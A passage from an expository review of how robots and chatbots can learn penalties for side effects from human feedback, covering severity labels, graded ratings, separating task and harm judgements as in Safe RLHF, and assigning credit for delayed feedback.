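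The severity labels changed very little. Plain and annotated approval led to similar amounts of damage, and both needed many samples. The researchers also measured how well the robot's model recognised each kind of effect, using the F1 score. This is 1 if the model finds every case without false alarms, and 0 if it never identifies one correctly. The table gives the scores for mild effects, then for severe ones:

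| Feedback | Vases, avoidable | Vases, unavoidable | Box pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0.00 / 0.40 | 0.00 / 0.40 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Annotated approval | 0.00 / 0.40 | 0.00 / 0.40 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Corrections | 0.00 / 0.60 | 0.00 / 0.50 | 0.00 / 0.42 |
| Annotated corrections | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.86 | 0.89 / 0.89 |

Plain approval could not have scored above zero on mild effects because the robot recorded every disapproved action as severe. This does not explain the zeros for annotated approval, which could have scored higher.

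Severity may make no difference to the robot's route when damage is easy to avoid. In the box task, the researchers' own method, which switches between types of feedback, also scored zero at identifying severe effects, yet its robot caused none. Wrapping the box takes one move, so a robot that mistook a severe effect for a mild one would still wrap it. But this can't explain why annotated approval failed to identify the effects, or why it made no difference when broken vases were unavoidable.

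The model was able to use severity labels. When the simulated trainer corrected the robot's actions and named the severity, the score for mild effects rose from zero to between 0.89 and 1.00.

In the box task, overall accuracy was 61.57 per cent with either form of approval. A model that labels every action harmless would have this accuracy if 61.57 per cent of the actions were harmless. Its F1 score for harmless actions would then be 2 × 0.6157/(1 + 0.6157) = 0.76, which is the score Anand and Saisubramanian report. With either form of approval, the model appears to have predicted no side effects, so its predictions did not distinguish mild side effects from severe ones.

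A likely cause is that Anand and Saisubramanian's published algorithm starts by marking every action in every state as safe, then changes the entries as answers arrive. Suppose 100 entries involve breaking a vase on carpet, with four moves in each of 25 states. Twenty random questions change 20 of them to "mild", but the other 80 still count as "safe". A model whose only inputs are whether there is a vase and a carpet will predict the majority label, "safe". Twenty corrections in different states would change 60 entries, because each correction marks three of the four moves as unacceptable, and the majority label would then be right.

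This explanation assumes that the model also trains on the untouched entries, which the algorithm suggests but doesn't confirm. If the explanation is correct, the result is weak evidence against asking about severity, because it would show only that the robot had too few answers about harmful actions. That shortage would also explain why both forms of approval needed so many samples.

The study can't show whether naming a severity is worth a person's effort, because it had no human participants. The researchers set the cost of an annotated approval at 7 and a plain one at 9, even though naming the severity seems like extra work.

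### More than one threshold

A robot can also recover severity from binary answers if the questions use more than one threshold. It could ask whether the trainer minds a stain at all, and then whether they consider it severe. A stain on the doormat gets a "bad" only for the first question, while a stain on the rug gets one for both. If each "bad" adds 5 to the penalty, route A totals 2 × (5 + 5) = 20 and route B totals 3 × 5 = 15, which are the true values.

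The two questions show only that the rug is worse than the doormat, and somebody still had to choose the two 5s. Asking how many extra moves the trainer would accept would give the penalty real units. If the trainer would accept a detour of four moves to spare the doormat but not one of six, the penalty is about five moves. But the trainer then has to work out how much delay a stain is worth, and approval was attractive partly because it avoided that calculation.

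Using several trainers could provide several thresholds without any extra questions. Suppose people's thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 20. A quarter will reject a penalty of 5 and half will reject a penalty of 10, so the robot can infer the severity from the share of people who press "bad". This works only if the robot knows how the thresholds are distributed. If half of the trainers object to any mark and the other half object to nothing below 50, then half will press "bad" for the doormat and the same half will press "bad" for the rug, so the robot will treat them as equally bad.

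People may not differ along a single scale from strict to lenient. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) compares two reviewers who scored recordings of an AI agent's work. One gave scores 0.79 standard deviations lower than the other for the same batches, but flagged critical failures in 2.0 per cent of cases, compared with the other's 5.0 per cent. This reviewer was stricter on graded items but more lenient on serious failures, so no single adjustment for leniency would correct both differences.

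A trainer could instead press the button more times for a worse effect, and the robot could add up the presses. Two presses for the rug and one for the doormat would give the correct ratio. But the total also depends on how long the robot stays on the rug or doormat and how impatient the trainer is, so a slow robot on the doormat could get more presses than a fast one on the rug.

### Learning from inconsistent answers

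People don't always give the same answer about the same stain. If they reject worse effects more often, their inconsistency carries information about severity. A common model for this is the logistic formula:

*P(bad) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(R_N(s, a) − t)))*

Here *t* is the penalty at which the trainer rejects an action half the time, and *β* determines how sharply the rejection rate changes near *t*. With *t* = 5 and *β* = 0.4, the trainer rejects bare floor (penalty 0) 12 per cent of the time, the doormat (5) 50 per cent and the rug (10) 88 per cent.

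To work backwards from these percentages, the robot takes the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the chance of "bad" divided by the chance of "good":

*ln(P(bad) / P(good)) = β(R_N(s, a) − t)*

The log-odds are −2 for the floor, 0 for the doormat and 2 for the rug, but other penalties fit these numbers equally well. The log-odds are the same if the penalties are 0, 50 and 100, with a threshold of 50 and a *β* of 0.04, or if the penalties are 10, 15 and 20, with a threshold of 15 and a *β* of 0.4. In general, every probability stays the same if all the penalties and the threshold are multiplied by a positive number and *β* is divided by it, or if the same amount is added to all the penalties and the threshold, so no number of "good" and "bad" labels can determine both the scale and the threshold.

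Knowing that bare floor is harmless fixes the zero point. The rug is then (2 − (−2))/(0 − (−2)) = 2 times as bad as the doormat, whatever the scale. This ratio is enough to choose between routes A and B. It is also enough for a planner with a slack, because that planner never adds penalties and moves together. A planner that uses a weighted sum of penalties and moves also needs the scale.

Item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate question difficulty and student ability together, has the same ambiguity. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the theory to verdicts on AI systems' answers. The method estimates two numbers for each criterion and averages over the unknown quality of the answers. This averaging requires an assumption about how quality is distributed, and that assumption fixes the scale.

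The logistic method depends on the trainer being inconsistent by the right amount. A perfectly consistent trainer rejects the doormat and the rug every time, so the robot can't tell which is worse. The simulated trainers in the 2022 comparison were perfectly consistent. Lapses of attention also distort the estimates. If a trainer notices a hairline crack in the heirloom only three times in four, the log-odds of rejection can't exceed ln 3, or about 1.1. The robot's penalty for the crack is then at most 5 + 1.1/0.4, or about 7.75, which is less than the rug's.

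Estimating these percentages also takes many answers. With 100 independent judgments of each surface, the estimated ratio of 2 has a standard error of about 0.3. With 25, the standard error is about 0.6, and the robot would pick the wrong route roughly one time in five, because it does so whenever its estimate falls below 1.5. A person who remembers their last answer and repeats it adds no new information, so the judgments would have to come from different occasions or different people.

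### Grades for whole journeys

A trainer who can choose among "very bad", "bad", "okay" and "good" can express severity directly. White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show people short clips of an agent's behaviour and learn a reward function from the grades. The model gives each clip a score *G*, which is the discounted sum of the predicted rewards within it, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Boundaries *B₀*, *B₁* and so on divide this range into grades, and the chance that a person gives grade *i* is proportional to

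*e^(−c(G − B_i)(G − B_(i+1)))*

The exponent is positive only for the grade whose two boundaries the score falls between, which makes that grade the most likely. The number *c* reflects how noisy the person's grades are. For example, with boundaries at 0.3 and 0.8 and *c* = 30, a clip that scores 0.5 has about a 99 per cent chance of getting the middle of three grades.

White and colleagues sort the clips by predicted score and place the boundaries between grades so that each grade contains as many clips as the person assigned to it. If someone calls three of ten clips "bad", the lowest boundary goes halfway between the third-lowest and fourth-lowest scores. This adapts to harsh and generous graders, but the boundaries depend on which clips people saw. The scale is also arbitrary, because the worst clip always scores 0 and the best always scores 1.

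*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* argues that this model pulls every clip towards the middle of its grade, which can rule out the person's true reward function. The paper's method takes one clip from each grade, ranks the clips by predicted score, and penalises differences between the ranks and the grades. Without further assumptions, grades show only that every clip with a higher grade has a higher total reward than every clip with a lower one. The paper proves that its method finds exactly the reward functions that satisfy this condition, provided people grade without error.

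Ranking totals can show roughly how many times worse one kind of damage is than another, because each total is a sum over several actions. If a trainer grades two squares of rug as worse than three squares of doormat, the rug must be more than 1.5 times as bad. If they grade two squares of rug as better than five squares of doormat, it must be less than 2.5 times as bad. Enough such grades would narrow the ratio down, as long as the damage adds up and the trainer counts it that way. The scale of the penalties remains unknown, since doubling every penalty preserves the order.

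A slider gives more direct information about differences. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), people compared two routes and indicated how strongly they preferred one. The robot learned much better from this than from plain choices, both in simulation and with real users. The users found plain choices slightly easier and, to the researchers' surprise, did not find the slider more expressive.

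*Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses the grades to train the policy, moving it further from badly rated behaviour than from well-rated behaviour. That could steer a robot away from the rug more strongly than from the doormat, but the extra training signal acts on the policy and does not quantify how bad either stain is.

### How consistently people use a scale

Adding levels to a grading scale does not always improve performance. In a study by White and colleagues, one author graded a simulated running robot on scales with two to eight levels. Scales with three to seven levels led to better performance than those with two or eight, but each result comes from only three runs, and the grader knew the method. With simulated grades, extra levels helped a two-legged walker but hurt a four-legged one.

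The researchers also recruited 20 people who could grade clips only as "good" or "bad". These participants judged about 14 clips a minute, while the rate for comparing pairs of clips was 8.7 comparisons a minute. This shows that people can judge single clips quickly, but not that they can use a finer scale well. The researchers warn that grades may become inconsistent as people tire, and that a model learns less well when nearly all clips get the same grade. Clips of a robot that seldom damages anything would nearly all get the same grade.

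The eight participants in the ranking study chose their own scales, using between 4 and 12 grades, and some gave a grade to only one clip. They often gave different grades to clips that scored about the same on the task's own measure. The ranking method still learned better from their grades than White and colleagues' method did, perhaps because it doesn't rely on where each person draws the boundaries between grades.

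People also disagree with their own earlier grades. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018) measured this among people judging machine translations, using a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Raters agreed with themselves at 0.40 on a five-point scale and at 0.51 when they chose between two translations. Agreement between different raters was only about 0.23 with either method. It improved when the researchers adjusted for each person's habit of favouring one part of the scale.

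Judging a robot's effect on people may be easier. For *A Graph Neural Network to Model Disruption in Human-Aware Robot Navigation* (2021), four people scored robots moving around humans, and each scored 200 of the situations twice. On the first of two questions, each person's repeated scores matched almost perfectly, and most pairs of raters agreed substantially. They were less consistent on the second question, and the researchers suggest that people differ about how a robot should move to reach its goal efficiently. This study is the closest evidence on grading side effects, but four raters are too few to show how much households vary.

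A robot could measure its trainer's consistency by occasionally repeating a question. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests counting two answers on a 100-point scale as the same if they differ by no more than, for example, 15 points. If the grades for the doormat and the rug are closer together than the trainer's repeated grades for the rug, one grade for each is not enough to tell them apart. Repeating questions also reveals slow changes. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), scientists' ratings of the same research idea shifted from one round to the next.

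Reference examples may help trainers score more consistently. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023), the trainer sees four clips they have already scored next to each new one, and can revise the old scores. In a small test, about 300 scores were enough to teach a simulated robot arm to press a button, but the test didn't isolate the effect of the references. Evidence from chatbot evaluation is mixed. *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020) found that giving raters an anchor made their ratings more consistent in one set-up, but in the other it helped only with judgments of coherence, not of readability. An anchor can also bias all the ratings in the same direction, for example if the robot presents a ruined rug as its example of "mild".

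Even a perfectly consistent trainer grades everything they notice about a trip. If they give the robot two out of five for a slow trip that also dirtied the doormat, the grade doesn't show how much the stain lowered it.

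## Separating judgements of the task from judgements of side effects

A single approval button, like a single grade, combines the trainer's judgements of the task and of side effects. Suppose a push over the rug advances the task by 4 and causes a harm of 2, measured on the same scale. The trainer sees a net gain of 2 and presses "good", so the robot records a penalty of 0. If a push over bare floor would advance the task by 3 with no harm, the trainer would prefer it, because 3 is more than 2. But the robot compares 4 with 3 and chooses the rug route, because it has counted the task benefit twice, once through the trainer's approval and once in its own plan.

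A TAMER agent would choose correctly here because it has no separate task reward. It compares the trainer's net verdicts, 2 and 3, and chooses the floor. A robot makes the mistake only when it treats a net verdict as a penalty and then adds the task reward again.

The opposite mistake happens when the trainer presses "bad" because the robot is slow. The penalty method then records a side effect, although nothing got dirty. In the room where the direct route has 12 moves, three of them over the rug, and the way round has 30 moves over bare floor, the robot pushes the box on every move. Suppose the trainer disapproves of every push over the rug and, because the robot is slow, of a share *f* of the pushes over bare floor. The average learned penalty is then 10 for a push over the rug and 10*f* for a push over bare floor. The total penalty is 3 × 10 + 9 × 10*f* = 30 + 90*f* for the direct route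 and 300*f* for the way round. Once *f* exceeds one in seven, the direct route has the lower penalty, and the robot crosses the rug however much slack it has.

People punish slowness even when it is harmless. Trainers in the virtual dog experiment penalized a detour whose only fault was its length, though their instructions called for speed.

### Why more feedback doesn't help

Suppose the trainer's signal is a weighted sum of a task part and a side-effect part:

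*H(s, a) = w · T(s, a) − v · R_N(s, a)*

Here *T(s, a)* is how far the action advances the task, *R_N(s, a)* is the side-effect penalty, and the weights *w* and *v* are how much the trainer cares about each. In the first example both weights are 1, so the signal is 4 − 2 = 2. But a harmless push that helps a little (2 − 0) and a very damaging push that helps a lot (12 − 10) would produce the same signal.

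This ambiguity affects every action. Take any function *g(s, a)*, add *g/w* to the task part and add *g/v* to the penalty. The signal is then

*w(T + g/w) − v(R_N + g/v) = wT + g − vR_N − g = H*

which is the same as before. Since *g* can have a different value for every state and action, the penalties could be almost anything. More presses of the same button would give the robot a better estimate of *H*, but would not narrow down *g*. Requiring every penalty to be at least zero rules out some of the possibilities, but it sets no upper limit.

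### What would settle the penalty

A robot that already has a reliable task reward *T* can use it to separate the side-effect penalty from the human's signal *H*. With *v* set to 1, the penalty is *R_N = wT − H*. The robot can find *w* from harmless actions, because their penalty is zero. If a push over bare floor advances the task by 3 and gets a signal of +3, then *w* is 1. A push over the rug advances the task by 4 but gets +2, so its penalty is 4 − 2 = 2.

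The robot has to subtract the action's long-term value for the task from the trainer's signal, because a trainer who approves of a shortcut is thinking of the moves it will save later. The robot can calculate this value from its own model. Subtracting only the immediate task reward wouldn't help in the box problem, where every move loses one point, because it would change all the signals by the same amount. The trainer also has to judge progress as the robot does. If they don't realise that a harmless shortcut is worth 4 and give it only +1, the robot will treat the missing 3 points as a side-effect penalty.

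If the trainer can say only "good" or "bad", subtraction gives limits on the penalty instead of an exact value. Suppose the trainer accepts a push over the rug when it saves 12 moves, but rejects it when it saves 8. Avoiding the stain is then worth between 8 and 12 moves to them. In principle, a robot could use this to express the penalty in moves without asking anyone for a number. This is a deduction from the formula, not an experimental result. It requires a trainer who knows how many moves each push saves and weighs them consistently.

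The robot can also use features to separate the two parts, if it knows that progress depends only on distance and harm only on the surface. If a floor push that makes 4 units of progress gets +4 and a rug push that makes the same progress gets +2, the stain must account for the difference. But if the rug lies across the only shortcut, no floor push makes as much progress as a rug push, and the robot can't tell whether the trainer dislikes the stain or just gives less than proportional credit for large gains.

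In the box problem, the random forest that Saisubramanian and colleagues use has the surface as an input, but not progress. Complaints about speed still affect the penalty, because no other part of the model can account for them. They are averaged into the penalty for whichever surface the robot was crossing at the time.

### Letting the task reward correct the trainer

Another option is to leave the feedback undivided and combine it with a task reward that can correct its mistakes. Knox and Stone (2010) tested eight ways of doing this on Mountain Car in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, where "MDP reward" means the task reward. They guided a standard trial-and-error learner with approval models from two people who had trained TAMER agents, one a typical trainer and the other the best of 19. They wanted to combine TAMER's quick start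 with the better final performance that trial-and-error learners often reach.

The most direct method adds the predicted approval to the task reward. A method that Knox and Stone later named action biasing uses the approval only when the learner picks an action:

*a = argmax [Q(s, a) + β · Ĥ(s, a)]*

Here *Q* is the learner's own estimate of the action's long-term task reward, *Ĥ* is the predicted approval, and *β* is a weight. The approval affects what the learner tries, but not how it values the results. Control sharing instead lets the approval model choose the action some of the time. In all three methods, the trainer's influence shrank by 2 per cent after every episode. Action biasing earned the highest total reward with both approval models, followed by control sharing. With the typical model, several combinations did better than either the learner or the approval model alone.

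*Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) tested four of these methods again on Mountain Car and on a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. Action biasing and control sharing again did best. Adding approval to the reward made no significant difference on the pole task, even with the best weight tested.

They also let a trainer intervene while the agent was learning. The trainer's influence grew in situations they had recently commented on and faded elsewhere. Both methods outperformed the unaided learner, but one of the researchers did the training, and three runs per condition were too few for statistical significance.

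Knox and Stone deliberately make the influence of human feedback fade, because they treat the task reward as flawless by definition and the feedback as informative but error-prone. They want approval to speed up learning without changing which policy is best. With side effects, however, the task reward is incomplete. Suppose the robot's own estimate favours the rug by 18 moves, and the trainer's disapproval initially counts for 30 moves. After *n* deliveries it counts for 30 × 0.98*ⁿ*, which drops below 18 after 26 deliveries, and the robot goes back to the rug.

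Learning a penalty for side effects also does not fit the usual division of the field. Kaufmann and colleagues limit their survey to methods in which human feedback is the only source of truth about the objective, and exclude those in which it supplements a given objective. A robot that learns penalties needs two sources of truth, the manufacturer for the task and the trainer for the side effects.

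### Asking about side effects only

The simplest solution is to ask the trainer to ignore the task, which sets *w* to zero. Saisubramanian and colleagues' method assumes that feedback concerns side effects alone. Their simulated trainer had no opinion about speed, so it followed this rule perfectly. They also claim that keeping the task reward and the penalty separate helps users understand and control the trade-off between them. Mixed labels would undermine this benefit. A user who allows more slack expects the robot to take longer and cause fewer side effects, but if the penalty includes complaints about slowness, the robot may use the extra time to avoid "side effects" that are only delays.

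Some people judge this way without instructions, like the trainers in the garden experiment who rated only the ground the dog stepped on. The form of the question may also help. A trainer who sees only one push can't easily tell whether the whole route is slow, so random questions probably lead to fewer complaints about speed than live observation does.

None of this shows that people can ignore the task when asked to judge only side effects. The best evidence comes from training language models, where annotators judge text rather than a robot's behaviour.

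### Two verdicts on the same answer

Chatbot developers face a similar conflict. Refusing to answer a dangerous question is harmless but unhelpful, and answering it completely is the reverse. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, usually asks people which of two answers they prefer overall. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) instead asked people about helpfulness and harmlessness separately in *Safe RLHF*.

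Annotators first marked each answer as safe or harmful. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violations and animal abuse. The annotators then compared two answers to the same prompt and ranked them twice, once for each quality. The researchers used the helpfulness rankings to train a reward model, and the harmlessness rankings and safety labels to train a cost model, *C*. If *σ* is the logistic function, the cost model's predictions are

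*P(answer y is more harmful than answer z) = σ(C(y) − C(z))*

*P(answer y is harmful) = σ(C(y))*

The safety labels set the zero point of the cost, which rankings alone would leave undetermined. An answer with a positive cost is more likely to be harmful than safe, and a negative cost means the reverse.

To test whether separate questions made a difference, Dai and colleagues also collected overall preferences for the answers from their first round of training. Annotators agreed with each other 61.65 per cent of the time on the overall preference, 69.00 per cent on helpfulness and 66.53 per cent on safety. Two people choosing at random would agree about half the time, so even 69 per cent is modest. When the researchers spot-checked a tenth of the labels, they agreed with at least 90 per cent of the separate judgements but fewer than 80 per cent of the overall ones.

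The weighted sum may explain this. Annotators who give a single overall preference each choose their own *w* and *v*, so two people who agree about how helpful and how harmful each answer is can still disagree about which is better. Asking about helpfulness and harm separately removes this source of disagreement.

A model trained on the overall preferences became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with separate labels. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) compares the two kinds of label on three Alpaca models and finds that separate labels led to significantly better results on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

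### Who sets the exchange rate

Even with separate labels, someone must still decide how much helpfulness to give up for less harm. Dai and colleagues set a limit on the average cost and let the training procedure find the weight, *λ*. The procedure maximises the reward minus *λ* times the cost, raising *λ* when the average cost is above the limit and lowering it when the average is below. They compared this with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, using the language model GPT-4 as the judge. The lowest and highest weights sacrificed one quality for the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adjustable weight.

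Safe RLHF limits harm and then maximises helpfulness, whereas the planner used by Saisubramanian and colleagues limits how much task performance can be lost and then minimises harm. Both need separate signals for the task and for harm, because a limit on one is meaningless if its measure also includes the other.

After three rounds of training, the share of answers to the evaluation prompts that human judges considered harmful had fallen from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. In head-to-head comparisons, human judges also found the final model much more helpful than the original. These improvements can't all be attributed to the separate labels, because from the second round on the researchers also trained on prompts they had written to provoke harmful answers. Their comparison of separate labels with overall preferences covered only the first round.

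The researchers wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less, but found this too difficult to enforce, so they limited the average instead. This lets safe answers, which have negative costs, offset harmful ones. For example, nine answers at −1 and one at +8 average −0.1, which is within a limit of zero. Under the same rule, a robot could ruin a rug and stay within the limit by making nine clean deliveries. A penalty that never goes below zero prevents this, because clean deliveries then can't offset the damage.

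Later methods keep the separate signals but use them differently. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) criticises Safe RLHF for giving no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to respect its limit, and adds a constraint that must hold with high confidence. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) drops the assumption of a fixed length of interaction and gives convergence guarantees for its algorithms. This brings the approach closer to a robot's work, since Dai and colleagues trained only on single questions and answers. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off as the model generates an answer. A robot's owner might want something similar, to change the exchange rate without retraining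 the robot. But none of these changes would help if the annotators had mixed up the two qualities.

### Harms that are not on the list

Annotators in Safe RLHF worked from a list of 14 kinds of harm, but side effects are the harms that designers leave off such lists. The annotators also judged what an answer contained, which is easier than predicting what would happen if somebody acted on it.

*OOD-MMSafe* (2026), which tests models that read both text and images, suggests that this difference matters. Current RLHF methods handled openly malicious requests much better than harmful consequences of an action. Training on fixed preference data also helped less as models became more capable, and it made one model, Qwen3-VL, worse. Punctuation made up 56.1 per cent of the tokens (words or parts of words) that this training had shifted most, so the model seems to have learned more about the format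 of a safe answer than about danger. Giving the same model a written "safety constitution" helped considerably.

A person training a household robot needs a broad instruction, such as "press this button if the robot damages or disturbs anything", rather than a list. The broad instruction covers side effects that nobody anticipated, but people can disagree more about how to apply it. For example, they may disagree about whether blocking the hallway for a minute counts as a disturbance or as slow work.

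### What a second button costs

Safe RLHF needs four judgements for each pair of answers (two safety labels and two rankings), while an overall preference needs one. Dai and colleagues also found in advance that annotators might struggle with "artificially decoupled" qualities, so they wrote two guides with examples. Candidates had to show good English and match at least 90 per cent of the researchers' answers in a test. Of about 200 applicants, 70 stayed. The agreement figures therefore describe selected and trained workers, whereas a household can't exclude members who confuse slowness with dirt when they judge an agent.

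Some of this effort may be avoidable. *BSO* (2026) uses one preference between two answers and a safe-or-harmful flag for each, so annotators don't have to rank the answers by harmlessness. However, when Dai and colleagues replaced their cost model with a plain safety classifier, training reduced harm much less. The rankings seem to have included information about degrees of harm that the flags left out.

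A robot with a sound task reward needs even less from its trainer, because the reward already measures its progress. One button marked "damage" would be enough if people used it only for damage, but an impatient trainer with no other way to complain may also press it when the robot is slow. A second button marked "too slow" would let the trainer report this separately, and the robot could leave those presses out of the penalty or use them to reduce its slack. For the slow trip that dirtied the doormat, the trainer could press both. The studies above don't test this suggestion.

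Not everyone can easily operate another button. *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback* (2017) considers people who control a machine and train it at the same time. It notes that users of prosthetics can produce only a limited number of clean, reproducible control signals. A user who reserves one of these signals for "damage" can't use it to move a prosthetic arm.

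For most trainers, the benefit of a second button depends on how often speed and cleanliness conflict. If the quickest route is also the cleanest, a trainer who dislikes delays will steer the robot away from the rug anyway, and one button is enough. If the rug lies across the shortcut, the robot will go back over it when complaints about slowness affect as few as one in seven pushes across the bare floor, and preventing that is worth the small extra effort of a second button. The second button won't help with timing. If the trainer presses "damage" two seconds after the box has left the rug, the robot may still attribute the damage to the bare floor.

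## Matching late disapproval to the action that caused it

A person needs time to notice a stain and press a button, and the robot keeps moving in the meantime. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which earlier actions a feedback signal refers to. If the delay is only reaction time, a learner can allow for it fairly well. Stains that the owner finds hours later and damage that builds up over many actions are much harder to trace.

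### Sharing the blame among recent steps

Knox and Stone judge that trainers can label single actions that are several seconds apart, but not several actions per second. For fast tasks, TAMER therefore treats the target of each signal as uncertain. It uses a probability density *f(x)*, a curve that shows how likely a trainer is to respond *x* seconds after an event. Each recent step gets credit equal to the probability that the trainer was responding to it:

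*credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = b to x = a*

Here the step began *a* seconds before the signal and ended *b* seconds before it. The credits add up to 1 because Knox and Stone assume that every signal refers to exactly one step. They admit this will sometimes be wrong, but expect little harm because the credit is spread over neighbouring steps.

Their example curve is a gamma distribution with shape 2.0 and scale 0.28. It peaks at 0.28 seconds, and the average delay is 0.56 seconds. The area under it up to *x* is 1 − e^(−*x*/0.28)(1 + *x*/0.28). For a robot that takes a step every half second, a signal at the end of a step gives these credits:

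| When the step took place | Credit |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 seconds before the signal | 0.53 |
| 0.5 to 1.0 seconds before | 0.34 |
| 1.0 to 1.5 seconds before | 0.10 |
| 1.5 to 2.0 seconds before | 0.02 |

If the push over the rug was the robot's latest step when the disapproval arrives, it gets 53 per cent of the blame, and the harmless pushes before it share the rest. If the robot has taken one more harmless step by then, that step gets 53 per cent and the rug push gets only 34 per cent.

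TAMER multiplies each step's features by that step's credit before it adjusts the weights. In the second case, with both weights at 0, a learning fraction of 0.2 and a signal of −1, the weight for rug falls by about 0.07 (0.2 × 0.34) and the weight for bare floor falls by about 0.13 (0.2 × 0.66), so the robot now prefers the rug.

Praise for clean pushes elsewhere can correct this. If the trainer has already taught the robot a floor weight of +1, the prediction for the same mixture of steps is 0.34*r* + 0.66, where *r* is the weight for rug. This equals −1 only when *r* is about −4.9, so repeated signals push the rug's weight well below the floor's. The overshoot does no harm in TAMER, which needs only the right ranking, but a penalty of 4.9 would be nearly five times too high.

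In practice, TAMER gives no credit to the last 0.2 seconds before a signal, because Knox and Stone assume that nobody reacts that fast. Starting the same curve 0.2 seconds later changes the credits to 0.29, 0.49, 0.17 and 0.04, so a rug push in the step before the latest one now gets the largest share. For Mountain Car, which has 150-millisecond steps, they used a flat curve from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds before the signal. A signal at the end of a step then gives that step nothing, the one before it 0.25, and the two before that 0.375 each.

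The errors matter less on a wide rug because they fall mostly at its edges. With the original curve, if the robot makes three rug pushes in a row and the trainer presses "bad" one step late each time, about 77 per cent of the blame is assigned to the rug, compared with 34 per cent for a single push.

*Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* applied a gamma curve to recordings of spoken feedback, but multiplied the feedback itself by each step's credit. A rug push with a credit of 0.34 then receives a signal of −0.34 instead of −1, so the delay also makes the damage look milder.

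### Fixed delays and fading memories

MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual reaction delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their COACH algorithm accounts for it by skipping a fixed number of the most recent actions when it applies a signal. On the TurtleBot, it skipped six steps of 33 milliseconds each, or about 0.2 seconds.

To reach further back, COACH keeps an eligibility trace, a running record of past actions that fades with every step:

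*e ← λ · e + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)*

The state and action here are those from six steps ago. The policy changes by *α · f · e*, where *α* is the step size, *f* is the trainer's signal, and *e* is the trace. The number *λ*, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly older actions fade from the trace.

The TurtleBot had two traces, and the trainer's choice of signal determined which one was used. An action's influence halved in just under half a second for +1 and −1, where *λ* was 0.95, and in nearly four minutes for +4, where *λ* was 0.9999. A single +4 could therefore reward a whole lesson, and the trainer used this to teach the robot to drive to the cylinder. TAMER could not reinforce such a long history, and MacGlashan and colleagues had expected it to fail at this task.

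The long trace was used only for praise. When a "bad" arrives two seconds after the rug push, the short trace gives the push about 6 per cent of the weight it gives the action just before the signal. A "very bad" button with the long trace would penalise the push more heavily, but it would penalise every other action on the trip almost as much.

*GUIDE* also assumes a constant delay, and shifts all feedback earlier by two seconds in a bowling game and by one second in two navigation games. The researchers chose these values in preliminary trials on themselves and used them for all 50 trainers. A constant delay is more plausible here than with a button, because the trainers rated the agent continuously by moving a mouse. Still, trainers who scored better on a reflex test tended to produce agents that were better at hide-and-seek, perhaps because their ratings matched the right moments more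 closely.

Such errors could matter more for *Pref-GUIDE*, which reuses these ratings. It takes ten successive ratings from a five-second window and compares every pair, giving 45 comparisons. If the assumed delay is off by half a second, the low rating meant for the rug push goes to the action next to it, and the rug push is then ranked above that action.

A more precise signal may come from the trainer's brain. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) reviews work that uses recordings from scalp electrodes as feedback. When a person sees an error, the recording typically shows a negative peak after 80 to 300 milliseconds and a positive one after 200 to 500. Using this signal would avoid the delay of pressing a button, but the person still has to notice the error as it happens.

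### Feedback that is late, patchy and short-lived

In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) tested how irregular delays affect learning. Their simulated observer sent +1 or −1, sometimes failed to respond, and in some tests stopped altogether after 30 episodes. In tests with delays, 30 per cent of signals arrived immediately, 60 per cent one step late and 10 per cent two steps late. An agent that credited every signal to its latest action would therefore match 70 per cent of them to the wrong action. The learner assumed that all three delays were equally likely, which was inaccurate but covered every delay that occurred.

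Their method trains a deep Q-network (DQN) to estimate each action's long-term task reward. It trains a second neural network to estimate the observer's approval in the same way as Deep TAMER. The agent combines the two estimates much as in Knox and Stone's action biasing, and the weight on approval also shrinks during training.

In an 8-by-8 maze, the observer approved of moves that brought the agent closer to the goal. Adding prompt feedback to the task reward helped an ordinary DQN, but when the feedback was delayed, the agent did about as well as one without feedback. Less frequent feedback hurt every method, Deep TAMER most. After the observer left, Deep TAMER stopped improving, but DQN-TAMER kept learning from the task reward. DQN-TAMER also did best in a second game, in which a taxi had to pick up a passenger and drop them off.

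Arakawa and colleagues also built a small robot car that learned from a real person's facial expressions. Its software treated a happy face as approval and expressions such as anger or sadness as disapproval. It confused approval with disapproval about 15 per cent of the time, but the car still learned its maze. The demonstration did not compare methods.

These results are less encouraging for side effects. Neighbouring moves in a maze often deserve the same feedback, so crediting a signal to the wrong one does little damage, but the error matters more for a single push over a rug because the moves around it deserve the opposite feedback. Much of DQN-TAMER's robustness also comes from the task reward, which can correct mistakes about the way to the goal but contains no information about rugs.

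### When the owner finds the stain in the evening

An owner may come home, find a stain and press "bad" long after the robot caused it, a delay that no curve of reaction times covers. If the robot is on its charger by then, a window of the last four seconds contains only charging, so the robot learns that charging is bad. In 2009, Knox and Stone named hidden behaviour and delayed results as problems for future work.

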